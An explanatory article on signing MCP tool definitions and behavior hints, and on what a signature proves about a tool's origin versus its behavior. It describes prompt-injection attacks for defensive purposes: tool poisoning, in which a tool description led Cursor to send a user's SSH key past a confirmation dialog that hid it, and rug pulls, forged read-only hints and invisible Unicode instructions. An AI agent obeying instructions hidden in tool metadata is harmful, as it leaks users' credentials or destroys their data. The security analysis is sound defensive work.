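# Signed tool metadata: what a signature proves about a tool's origin and its behavior

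## Tool definitions, behavior hints and digital signatures

Signed tool metadata is a description of a software tool, written for an AI agent to read and digitally signed by the tool's publisher. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software does it. Each operation the software can perform, such as looking up a record, sending an email or deleting a file, is a tool. The model usually cannot see the tool's code, so it relies on the short description that comes with the tool. The person or program that decides whether to allow a call very often relies on it too. A signature can show which key signed the description and whether anyone has altered the signed parts since, but not whether the description is true.

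Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024. A client on the AI application's side fetches tool descriptions, checks them and sends calls. A server, running on the user's own machine or remotely, supplies the descriptions and carries out the calls. The announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) puts downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Many of those downloads are automatic, so the figure doesn't measure the number of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the directory of its Claude assistant, with millions of daily users.

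### One call, from listing to result

Take a fictional tool, `search_notes`, with which a note-taking service lets agents look things up in a user's saved notes. The server describes it like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "title": "Search notes",
  "description": "Find saved notes that contain a phrase. Never alters a note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
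      "phrase": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["phrase"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "matches": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
    },
    "required": ["matches"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true
  }
}
```

This block is the tool definition. The two schemas define the format of the input (a phrase) and the output (a list of matching notes). The optional `annotations` field describes how the tool behaves, here with the single entry `readOnlyHint: true`. The second sentence of the description repeats this in English. Both are the server's claims about its own behavior.

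The client obtains the definition by sending the server a `tools/list` request. Requests and replies use JSON-RPC 2.0, a text format that the base specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires. The server replies with a list of definitions. Since the July revision, the reply also includes a lifetime, during which the client can reuse the list without asking again. The lifetime is five minutes in the sample reply on the specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol). The reply also has a scope. If the scope is "public", a shared gateway may keep a copy and give it to other clients, according to the protocol's Python reference, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*. A client may therefore receive a definition from a machine other than the one that produced it.

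The client then puts the definitions into the model's context, the text available to the model when it answers. If the user asks what they wrote about the boiler, the model compares the question with the descriptions, picks `search_notes` and fills in "boiler" as the search phrase. The server's wording influences which tool the model picks. Microsoft (2026) warns that changing a tool's metadata can redirect an agent as effectively as changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer gives the model.

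Before making the call, the client has to decide whether to ask the user. MCP prescribes no particular interface for this. Its tools page recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the arguments before sending them. These are recommendations (SHOULD, in specification language), not requirements (MUST). If the call goes ahead, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs its code and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, which writes the answer about the boiler.

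In the standard exchange, the client receives a tool's definition before the call and the result afterwards, but no independent evidence of what the code did. For example, a version of `search_notes` that deleted every note it found could return the same list of matches as one that only searched.

A server may also add, drop or rewrite tools over time, and it may offer different tools to callers with different permissions. A server that supports change notifications should alert subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but this too is only a recommendation.

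### The four behavior hints

The March 2025 revision of the protocol added annotations to describe, for example, whether a tool is read-only or destructive (change log, Model Context Protocol, 2025). Besides a display title, there are four annotations, each true or false. The Python reference gives their exact meanings and defaults. The client decisions in the last column come from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

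| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Client decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry safely after a failure |
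| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false, so `search_notes`, which is read-only, can leave them out. It also leaves out `openWorldHint`, which defaults to true, so the client should treat the returned notes as text that a stranger may have written. This is sensible because people paste web pages and emails into their notes.

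The defaults describe the worst case, so a tool with no annotations is presumed to modify things, perhaps destructively, to be unsafe to repeat and to reach the outside world. Any departure from a default therefore implies that the client can be less cautious. An explicit `destructiveHint: true` only repeats what a careful client already assumes, while `readOnlyHint: true` implies that the client can drop a safeguard. A dishonest server can therefore benefit from falsely setting the same values that are useful when an honest server sets them.

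A tool marked "read-only" can still cause harm, because the hint concerns only changes to the tool's environment. For example, a search tool could secretly copy each search phrase to an advertiser without changing any notes, and its publisher could argue that the hint was accurate.

Many servers ship without hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. As of the March 2026 post, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was a read-only mode at GitHub, the code-hosting company, which about 17% of users had switched on. Coverage may be improving. The software developer Marc Nuri reports on a personal blog that by October 2026 both Anthropic's directory and OpenAI's plugin review required annotations before listing a server. Requiring annotations does not ensure that they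 are accurate.

### The rule on trust and the dispute behind it

The weakness of self-description was clear before annotations shipped. During review of the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers acknowledged that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

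The March 2026 post, which recounts the exchange, calls the outcome a compromise. Every annotation became a "hint" that clients had to treat as untrusted by default, and each client could decide how much weight to give hints based on the information it had about the server.

That did not answer Spahr-Summers's question. The main use of `readOnlyHint: true` is to skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the client believes it. A malicious server can send the same line as an honest one, so the client must rely on other knowledge about the source to decide whether to believe the hint. A hint that a tool is dangerous is easier to believe, because a server has little reason to invent one. Such a hint could help a client that doesn't apply the cautious defaults, but it adds nothing for one that does.

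The 2026-07-28 specification keeps the compromise as a firm rule that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The Python reference moves closer to Hosmer's position, with a note that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers and that even the title may not describe the tool faithfully.

This depends on which servers count as "trusted", and the tools page gives no test for that. A company that runs its own servers behind its own login has good reason to trust them, much more than someone who installed a server found on the internet. According to the March 2026 post, most clients don't make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted. The person installing it may have seen little beyond a name and a description, yet the trust extends to whatever the server sends afterwards.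 In April 2026 engineers from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies took up the subject. Their charter, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, still lists as an open question how annotations should interact with trust, security and human approval.

### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Attackers can exploit misplaced trust in a tool's definition even when nothing is wrong with its annotations. In tool poisoning, they hide malicious instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads but the user usually does not. In a rug pull, they change the tool's definition or code after approval so that it acts against the user's interests.

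In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), security researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrate tool poisoning. They gave the coding agent Cursor a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read the user's configuration file and private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and to pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor complied. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog hid the argument containing the key, so the user couldn't see that the key was being sent. The demonstration involved one product in the spring of 2025, and clients have changed since, but a confirmation step protects users only to the extent that it shows them what they are approving.

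Invariant Labs recommended pinning to guard against rug pulls. The client stores a hash of the definition that the user approved and checks later copies against it. Creating a digital signature also starts with a hash.

### How a digital signature works

A hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing `true` to `false` in the `search_notes` definition gives a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. Because the function works on exact bytes, two copies of a definition that differ only in the order of their fields have different hashes, even though they mean the same thing. Whoever computes a hash and whoever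 checks it must therefore agree on the same exact layout.

A client that pins the hash of a tool definition can detect later changes to the definition, but it cannot determine who made them or whether the first copy came from the real publisher. Signatures address origin with a key pair, two mathematically linked values that the publisher generates together. The publisher keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a definition, the publisher's software combines the definition's hash with the private key to produce the signature. To verify the signature, the client computes the hash of the definition it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

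RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the mechanism in miniature. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key the number 7, and suppose that the definition's hash is 4. (Real hashes are vastly larger, and real RSA adds a padding step.) The publisher raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves the remainder 16.

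The signature is 16. The client, which knows only the public key, raises the signature to the power 3 and again takes the remainder:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves the remainder 4.

The result equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the definition in transit, changing its hash to 5, the client would have seen that 4 and 5 didn't match and rejected the copy. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use that to work out the private key. A typical real key replaces 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and the scheme is safe only as long as nobody can factor it. Newer schemes use different mathematics, but the signer and verifier follow the same steps.

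Successful verification shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not identify the signer, because a public key is only a number and anyone, including an attacker, can generate a key pair. A certificate is a short document in which a certificate authority, an organization that checks applicants' identities or their control of a web domain, states that a public key belongs to a named party for a given period. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key, and the client checks that signature with the authority's public key, which typically comes with the client's operating system or browser. Web browsers do much the same when they open a secure page. The client then relies on the authority to have checked the name properly and on the publisher to have kept its private key secure.

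The publisher would sign all or some of the fields in the `search_notes` definition, depending on the signing scheme. The client would check the certificate, confirm that it names the expected party, such as the domain `notes.example`, and verify the signature on the definition it received. If a gateway had changed `readOnlyHint` from false to true, verification would fail, provided that the signature covered that field. Verification would still succeed if the publisher itself had written `true` and then shipped code that deletes notes, because the signature is computed only from the text of the definition.

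## What a valid signature on a tool definition proves

MCP has no procedure for signing tool definitions, so developers who want signatures have had to design their own. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (January 2026), a draft for the Assay command-line software, describes one in enough detail to apply to `search_notes`.

### Signing `search_notes`

Under the Assay draft, the publisher's software signs the whole definition except the field that will hold the signature. It first has to fix the exact bytes to sign, because programs can differ in how they order fields, use spacing and write numbers. Sharif (2026) points out in *MCPS*, a proposed security layer for MCP, that the JavaScript runtime Node.js writes the value 1.0 as `1`, while Python keeps it as `1.0`. If the input schema of `search_notes` contained a minimum score of 1.0, a publisher using Python and a client using JavaScript would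 compute different hashes from the same definition, and the client would reject a genuine signature.

RFC 8785, a specification for writing JSON in a single canonical form, removes the ambiguity. Fields go in a fixed order with no spaces between them, and each number has one permitted spelling, so 1.0 always becomes `1`. In this form, `search_notes` is one line of 379 bytes:

```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Find saved notes that contain a phrase. Never alters a note.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"phrase":{"type":"string"}},"required":["phrase"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_notes","outputSchema":{"properties":{"matches":{"items":{"type":"string"},"type":"array"}},"required":["matches"],"type":"object"},"title":"Search notes"}
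```

The software computes the SHA-256 hash of this line and records it in a signature block. It then puts a short header in front of the line and signs the two together with an algorithm called Ed25519. The header gives the type of document and the length of each part:

```
DSSEv1 35 application/vnd.assay.tool+json;v=1 379 {"annotations":...
```

Without the header, an attacker might present a signature that the publisher made on another kind of document as a signature on a tool. The signer and verifier must use identical headers, but one of the draft's examples gives the length of the type label as 38 bytes when it is 35. Software that copied the wrong number would produce signatures that correct clients reject.

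Finally, the software adds the signature block to the definition, and the server sends both in its reply to `tools/list`.

### What the client can conclude

A client that follows the draft then does roughly the following:

1. It removes the signature block and puts the rest of the definition in canonical form.
2. It hashes the result and compares the hash with the recorded one.
3. It finds the public key in its own list of trusted keys, using an identifier in the signature block.
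4. It rebuilds the header and uses the public key to check the signature.

A valid signature is evidence of a tool definition's origin only if the key that verifies it is on a list of trusted keys. A signature block may include a copy of the public key for testing, but the draft forbids clients to base trust on that copy alone. Someone who altered the definition could sign the new text with a new key and include the matching public key, and the signature would still verify.

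If every check succeeds, the client can conclude that the holder of this key signed these bytes, but not when. The Assay draft and Sharif's both record a signing time, but they put it outside the signed text, where anyone can change it. An old definition therefore keeps a valid signature. Suppose that a later version of `search_notes` also deletes duplicate notes, and the publisher changes `readOnlyHint` from `true` to `false` to match. An intermediary could keep serving the earlier definition, and its signature would still verify. The client would wrongly treat the tool as read-only, even though nobody had forged or altered anything. The Assay draft acknowledges that it has no protection against such replays, and suggests adding a one-time value or using public logs of signatures.

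A signature also doesn't show that anyone at the publisher read the text before it went out. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes a server that can rewrite its self-description for each request and sign the new version automatically. An intruder who controlled the server program could get valid signatures on any text without copying the private key. AG2 recommends keeping the key out of the serving process where possible. A signature is stronger evidence if the publisher signs each release on a separate machine, but the client can't tell whether it does.

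### The attacks that verification stops

Verifying a signature lets a client detect whether an intermediary, such as a gateway, has changed the signed text. TLS, the ordinary encryption used on the web, doesn't provide this protection because it secures only the connection between the client and the machine at the other end, which may be the gateway that made the change. As AG2 explains, a signature travels with the document, so it still works after the document has been cached, stored on disk or passed through a registry. This is useful in MCP now that shared gateways may cache tool lists and serve them to other clients.

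Verification also stops an attacker from passing off a tool as another publisher's. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), which proposes a signing extension for MCP, describes a hypothetical attacker whose server offers a copy of a genuine tool called "SecureDocs Scanner". The copy has the same name, description and schema, and lists the same provider, "TrustedSoft Inc." The client receives two identical entries and may merge them, keeping the malicious one. The fake scanner then uploads every document it receives and reports that it found nothing sensitive. With signatures, the attacker can still copy the company's name into a tool description but can't sign that description with the company's key.

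Both protections disappear if the client accepts unsigned definitions, because an attacker can delete the signature. For this reason, an AG2 client with a verifier rejects anything unsigned. The Assay draft leaves the choice to the client's policy, and MCPS requires tool signatures only at its higher trust levels. Very few MCP tools can have signatures today, so a client that requires them would have to refuse nearly all tools.

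A failed check proves much less than a successful one. AG2 reports the same error for an altered document, an unexpected key and an algorithm that the client doesn't accept, but the Assay software distinguishes a valid signature made with an unknown key from an invalid signature. Some failures will have innocent causes. For example, a gateway that renamed tools to avoid clashes between servers would break the signatures in every MCP design discussed here.

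### Copied definitions and origin binding

An attacker who can't forge a signed tool definition can still copy a real one along with its signature. Suppose the server at `free-notes.example` sends a reputable company's signed definition of `search_notes` but runs its own code, which stores every search phrase for sale. The signature is valid because the company signed those bytes. The user may then see the company's name next to a tool that the company has never run.

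Sharif addresses this by including the publisher's web origin in the signed text. An origin is the protocol, host name and port of a web address, such as `https://notes.example`. The client compares the signed origin with the origin of the server it is connected to, and should warn the user or reject the tool if they differ. An attacker can't remove the origin without invalidating the signature.

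This protection is optional, and it conflicts with some legitimate uses. Some authors write tools for other people to run, and the draft lets them leave the origin empty. A shared gateway has a different origin from the publisher, so a strict client would flag legitimate copies that came through it. A publisher who wants gateways to offer the tool therefore has a reason to leave the field empty, but then a malicious server can reuse the definition too. A server that runs as a program on the user's computer may have no web origin to compare.

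Assay has no equivalent check. ETDI can use login tokens that name a particular tool and version. This stops someone from attaching a token to a different tool, but a word-for-word copy would still match.

Copying a signed agent card does less harm than copying a signed tool definition. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents find and call one another, an agent publishes a card that describes it and lists the addresses to call. A client that gets a signed card from the wrong place will still send its requests to the real agent. An MCP tool definition contains no address, so the client sends the call to whichever server supplied the definition.

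### Which fields the signature covers

A signature protects only the fields that the signer included, and the designs differ most in which fields those are. In Sharif's March 2026 draft, the signature covers the tool's name, its description, its input schema and the author's origin, but not the display title, the output schema or the annotations.

The consequences are easiest to see with a dangerous tool. Say that the note service also offers `purge_notes`, which deletes every note containing a phrase. The publisher honestly sets `readOnlyHint` to false, leaves the origin empty so that gateways can carry the tool, and signs this text:

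```json
{"author_origin":null,"description":"Delete saved notes that contain a phrase.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"phrase":{"type":"string"}},"required":["phrase"],"type":"object"},"name":"purge_notes"}
```

The signature doesn't cover `readOnlyHint`. If a gateway changes the hint to true and passes the definition on, the client still finds the signature valid, because the four signed fields haven't changed. Pinning doesn't help, because the hash that an MCPS client stores covers the same four fields. If the client skips confirmation for read-only tools, the agent can then delete notes without asking. A person who read the signed description would notice that it still contains the word "Delete", but the hint's main use is to spare people from reading and approving each call.

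MCPS also catches some cases of this by having each party sign every message it sends in full, including the annotations in a tool list. However, the signer is whoever serves the list, not the tool's author, so a gateway that signs its own messages would sign the altered hint along with everything else. It could replay the publisher's original message only briefly, because clients reject messages more than about five minutes old by default. For a definition that has passed through a gateway, the client can rely only on the four-field signature.

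Sharif's August 2026 revision of *MCPS* still leaves the annotations unsigned, since the signing procedure in section 6.3 lists the same four fields. The abstracts of both versions describe the signatures as "covering the full tool object", so anyone who read only the abstract would think that the annotations were protected. Annotations already existed when the draft was written, because its sample session uses the March 2025 revision of MCP, which introduced them. The draft's stated concern is hidden instructions in descriptions, and the four fields do cover those. Adding the annotations to the signed text would be a small change, but signatures made under the old and new rules would be incompatible.

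The same attack on `purge_notes` fails under the *Tool Signing Specification v1* because the canonical text includes the annotations, so changing the hint changes the hash. The draft could be clearer about this, since its table of signed fields shows only the name, description and input schema, but its rule is to sign the full definition minus the signature block. Assay's records of past decisions use a separate hash that omits the annotations, so an unchanged hash in those records is not evidence that the hints stayed the same.

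In the ETDI proposal, Bhatt and colleagues list the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version and required permissions as signed content. A publisher can add a hash of the backend interface that the tool uses, and any change to the definition requires a new signed version. The paper doesn't mention annotations, so each implementer must decide whether "the entire definition" includes them. The permissions provide some of the same information, since a publisher could sign a definition stating that `search_notes` needs permission only to read notes.

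An A2A signature covers an agent's card, not the definition of a single tool. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the card's required fields, which include the agent's name, description, version, addresses, capabilities and skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some tags, but none of the listed fields corresponds to `readOnlyHint`. The Agentic AI Foundation's page on the protocol describes the same basic procedure as in Assay: the signer puts the card into RFC 8785 canonical form, and the client checks the signature with the key named in the signature's header. The documentation of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust implementation of A2A, explains that the canonical form is useful because Rust and Python libraries put fields in different orders.

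Two descriptions with the same meaning can still differ in canonical form. For instance, leaving out `destructiveHint` means the same as setting it to true, but the resulting bytes differ. Under the A2A specification, signers and verifiers drop most fields that hold their default values before they canonicalize a card. None of the three MCP designs has such a rule, so a genuine signature would fail if an intermediary filled in the missing defaults.

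| Design | Signed content | Behavior hints | Tie to a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI, June 2025 | Name, description, both schemas, version, permissions | Not mentioned | None in the listed fields |
| MCPS, March and August 2026 | Name, description, input schema, author's origin | Not covered | Optional |
| Assay, January 2026 | Whole definition except the signature block | Covered | None |
| A2A agent card | Description of the agent, including its skills | No such field | Card contains the agent's addresses |

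### Signed text that a reviewer cannot see

Even when a signature covers every field, the signed text may include characters a person can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that ordinary fonts don't draw. Text written in them doesn't appear on screen but still reaches the model.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) tested eight ways of getting an attacker's text to the model. Rashidi built a malicious server and a client that communicated over the real protocol, and put the text in tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages or a definition that changed after approval. For each technique, Rashidi recorded whether the text arrived, whether a simple keyword filter missed it and whether it was absent from the view where a user approves the tool.

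All eight techniques got their text to the point where an agent would pass it to the model, and the filter missed four. Only one, which used characters that don't display in the description, was also invisible in the approval view. The reviewer saw a harmless sentence about formatting code, while the model would have received an additional instruction. Rashidi got the same pattern with three Python server libraries, two of which belong to the same official software kit.

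Rashidi simulated an approval view that removed invisible characters and didn't measure whether any model followed the hidden text, so the study gives no success rate for attacks on real products. It does show that nothing in the protocol makes the approval view match what the model receives. Rashidi knew of no mainstream client that replaced invisible characters with a visible mark.

Signing doesn't remove hidden text. The Assay draft keeps all Unicode characters unchanged, so a publisher who hides an instruction in a description signs it along with the rest. Rashidi makes the same point about signing schemes in general. If someone else inserts the instruction after signing, verification fails. A valid signature therefore narrows down who could have added the text, but the user still approves something they haven't read. It is up to the client to fix this, either by showing a placeholder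 for each invisible character or by refusing definitions that contain them.

### No common standard yet

A publisher who wanted to sign `search_notes` today couldn't count on any client to check the signature. As of November 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's index of proposals lists no accepted or final proposal on tool signing. It does list a finished framework for extensions, which might offer a way to add a signing scheme. MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a temporary working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the August version expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews or replaces it. ETDI is a research proposal with demonstration code, and Assay's specification is still a draft. The A2A protocol already includes optional signatures.

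The MCP designs are also incompatible with each other. A client written for MCPS would look for four fields and an ECDSA P-256 signature, and could not verify the Ed25519 signature that Assay puts on the whole definition.

### Dependence on the signature algorithm

These conclusions assume that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and that assumption can fail. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack affected no production systems.

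In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so nobody can tell from the statement whether any signature scheme used for tools is affected.

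If a signature algorithm failed, an attacker could sign a definition of `search_notes` in the publisher's name, and the client's checks would succeed. Older signatures would lose their value too, because a forger could give a new signature an old date, even if the date were part of the signed text. A client would need an independent record, such as a public log, to show that a signature existed before the algorithm failed. The Assay draft mentions such logs only as a future addition.

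Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026) reported the call in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* and described the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. By that measure, the MCP designs are not well prepared. Sharif's August draft permits only one algorithm and leaves negotiation between several to future versions, though it advises developers not to hard-code the choice. The first version of Assay's format also accepts only one algorithm.

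A2A is more flexible. In AG2, the client keeps a list of acceptable algorithms, and a card can carry several signatures. A publisher could add a signature made with a new algorithm while older clients continued to check the old signature. But a card passes if any of its signatures is valid, so if the old algorithm were broken, clients would remain open to forgeries until they removed it from their lists.

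## The steps from "the publisher says so" to "it is true"

A client that skips a confirmation because a signed definition contains `readOnlyHint: true` is inferring the behavior of code it can't see. The conclusion that a call to `search_notes` won't change anything depends on six premises, any of which could be false even if the other five are true.

1. The key signed this declaration. If `search_notes` also archived old notes, a gateway could switch its hint from false to true without invalidating an MCPS signature, which doesn't cover annotations.
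2. The key belongs to the named publisher. An impostor could get a certificate in the note company's name. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, attribute 193 certificates used on malicious Windows software to stolen identities of real people or companies.
3. The code that runs is the code the publisher described. An intruder could replace the search program on the server and leave the signed definition alone.
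4. The publisher knows what that code does. `search_notes` might rely on a database library that, unknown to the publisher, deletes notes more than a year old.
5. The publisher is honest about it. The publisher could deliberately insert advertising links into every note the tool finds, and sign `true` anyway.
6. All this still holds now. The hint may have been true in March, when the publisher signed it, but not since June, when a new version began merging similar notes.

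If a premise fails, the client loses its basis for relying on the hint, though the hint may still be true, since even a dishonest publisher can sign a true statement. Even if each of the six premises has only a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 6%.

### "Says", "speaks for" and "controls"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) uses a notation that separates making a statement from the statement being true. The notation came from research on how one computer should decide whether to obey a request from another. A principal is anything that can make a statement, including people, machines and cryptographic keys. "A says s" means that principal A has made the statement s, whether or not s is true. When a signature on s verifies with the public key K, anyone can conclude "K says s".

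The second relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, then whenever A says something, others may treat B as having said it too. A certificate contains a statement that a certain key speaks for a certain company.

Neither relation makes a statement true. For quotations, Lampson and colleagues point out that if A reports that B said something, B may never have said it, because A "could be mistaken or lying". A gateway that signs its own copy of a tool list is in A's position. Unless the copy also carries the publisher's signature, the client learns only what the gateway attributes to the publisher.

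The logic needs a third relation, "controls", to infer that a statement is true from the fact that someone says it. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, defines "A controls s" as shorthand for "if A says s, then s". With this relation, the whole inference about `search_notes` fits in seven lines. Let t be the tool, N the company that publishes it, K the company's key and S a certificate authority whose key the client already knows.

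| Line | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K says readOnly(t) | The signature on the definition verifies |
| 2 | S says (K ⇒ N) | The signature on the certificate verifies |
| 3 | S controls (K ⇒ N) | Assumption: S is an authority on whose key this is |
| 4 | K ⇒ N | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | N says readOnly(t) | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | N controls readOnly(t) | Added assumption: N is an authority on what t does |
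| 7 | readOnly(t) | Lines 5 and 6 |

Cryptography establishes lines 1 and 2 of the table. Line 3 requires trust, but only in the certificate authority's knowledge of keys. Line 6 is a separate assumption about the publisher, which none of the lines above it support.

No derivation can avoid line 6. Abadi and colleagues interpret "says" with possible worlds: a principal says whatever is true in every world that fits its statements, and the actual world need not be one of them. Suppose that `search_notes` deletes notes in the actual world, but the only world that fits what K, N and S say is one where it just reads them. Then lines 1 to 5 are true in the actual world and line 7 is false. The logic's rules never derive a false statement from true ones, so they can't derive line 7 from lines 1 to 5 alone.

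The calculus was designed mainly for requests, where the added assumption is much easier to justify. If s is "delete this file", the file's owner can make "A controls s" true by adding A to the list of people allowed to delete it, and the server will then delete the file when A asks. A client can't make a tool read-only by deciding that it is, and can only have good or bad reasons to believe the publisher.

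Lampson and colleagues accept one kind of statement on the speaker's word alone. If A says that B speaks for A, then B does, because A could have made all of B's statements itself. A company can therefore authorize a new signing key just by saying so. Abadi and colleagues hesitate to make this a general rule, since any member of a group could then admit new members.

MCP's rule about "trusted servers" lets a client assume line 6 for every hint on every tool that such a server offers. The assumption could be much narrower. Lampson and colleagues mention versions of "speaks for" that apply only to certain statements, such as requests to read one file. A client could likewise accept the note company's word about a tool that runs on the company's own machines, but not about one that a stranger hosts.

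### Where honesty and freshness come in

Line 6 lumps together the publisher's honesty, its knowledge and the match between its code and the code that runs. The calculus also leaves out time, so "says" doesn't distinguish a statement made today from one made last year. An earlier system, known as BAN logic after its inventors' initials, separates some of these. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, built it to find mistakes in the protocols that computers use to identify each other. Applied to a signed hint, three of its rules read as follows:

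- Message meaning: if the client believes that K is N's public key and sees a hint signed with it, the client may believe that N once said the hint.
- Nonce verification: if the client also believes that the hint is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange began, it may believe that N believes the hint now.
- Jurisdiction: if the client believes that N believes the hint, and also that N is an authority on the matter, it may believe the hint itself.

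With the signed definitions in the Assay and MCPS drafts, the client can apply only the first rule. The signature doesn't cover the signing date, so the client knows only that the company made the statements in the definition at some point. When the company serves the tool itself, MCPS can also let the client check that a message is recent, because the company signs a time and a one-time random value with each message.

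The second rule also infers what N believes from what N said, which is safe only if N is honest. Burrows and colleagues build this assumption into the logic by defining "said" so that the speaker believed the statement when sending it, and they don't try to handle untrustworthy participants. Abadi, one of the logic's inventors, returned to the problem with Tuttle in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (1991). The paper argues that honesty is a poor foundation, because some legitimate protocols require participants to forward messages they don't believe. Honesty is also hard to define, since whether a participant is honest can depend on everything else in the system.

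Abadi and Tuttle therefore remove belief from both rules. In their version, a fresh statement that N once made counts as one that N makes now, and a statement that N makes now is true if N has jurisdiction over it. These rules are simpler, but a client that uses them now needs evidence that the publisher is honest, as well as evidence that it knows its code, before granting it jurisdiction.

All three logics would use the single symbol t for both the program the publisher meant and the program that answers the call. Lampson and colleagues do describe how a machine can connect the two when it loads a program, by hashing the program text and checking that the hash belongs to the requested program. A remote client still has to trust the machine's report of what it is running.

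### The odds before and after verification

A client can usually believe a claim partially, so it helps to restate the problem in probabilities. Under Bayes's rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

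In a made-up group of 1,000 tool publishers, 950 are honest and 50 are not, so the odds of honesty are 19 to 1. If 60% of each group sign their definitions, there are 570 honest signers and 30 dishonest ones, and the odds among signers are still 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 60%, or 1, so the client learns nothing about a publisher's honesty from its signature.

A successful signature check does, however, make tampering much less likely. Suppose intermediaries alter one signed definition in 100, so the odds of tampering are 1 to 99. An unaltered definition always verifies, while an altered one verifies only if the attacker has the publisher's key, which happens in, say, one in 10,000 cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/10,000, and a successful check lowers the odds of tampering to 1 to 990,000.

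If the two risks are independent, the chance that a definition is both unaltered and from an honest publisher is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, before the check and just under 95% after it. Verification almost eliminates the risk of tampering, but the chance can't go above 95% because one publisher in 20 is dishonest. A client that faced far more tampering and fewer dishonest publishers would gain much more from the same signature.

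### Disclaimers from the designers

People who design these schemes say much the same. In the "Provenance vs Safety" section of the MCPS draft, Sharif warns that a malicious server operator can validly sign a poisoned definition, and adds that software should not treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe to run. This rule is slightly stricter than the arithmetic supports, since ruling out tampering raised the chance of a good definition by about a percentage point. It is still a sensible rule for developers, because people easily read a verified signature as a general endorsement.

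The draft's summary of threats is easier to misread, because it lists poisoned tool descriptions among the attacks that MCPS defends against and malicious tools from legitimate servers among those it doesn't. Both entries are correct only if the first means poisoning by someone other than the signer. At the highest of its five trust levels, MCPS also requires the authority that issues a party's credentials to have audited that party's security. An audit could be evidence of good behavior, but that evidence would come from the auditor's work, so the client would need grounds for trusting the auditor.

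Assay's *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) gives a similar warning about the hash that the software stores with each decision to allow, deny or escalate a tool call. It describes the feature as "digest visibility, not tool truth". The hash lets a reviewer check which definition the software had when it made the decision. According to the plan, the hash doesn't mean that the tool is safe, that anyone has verified a signature or that the implementation matches the definition. Assay's signatures don't show that the implementation matches the definition either.

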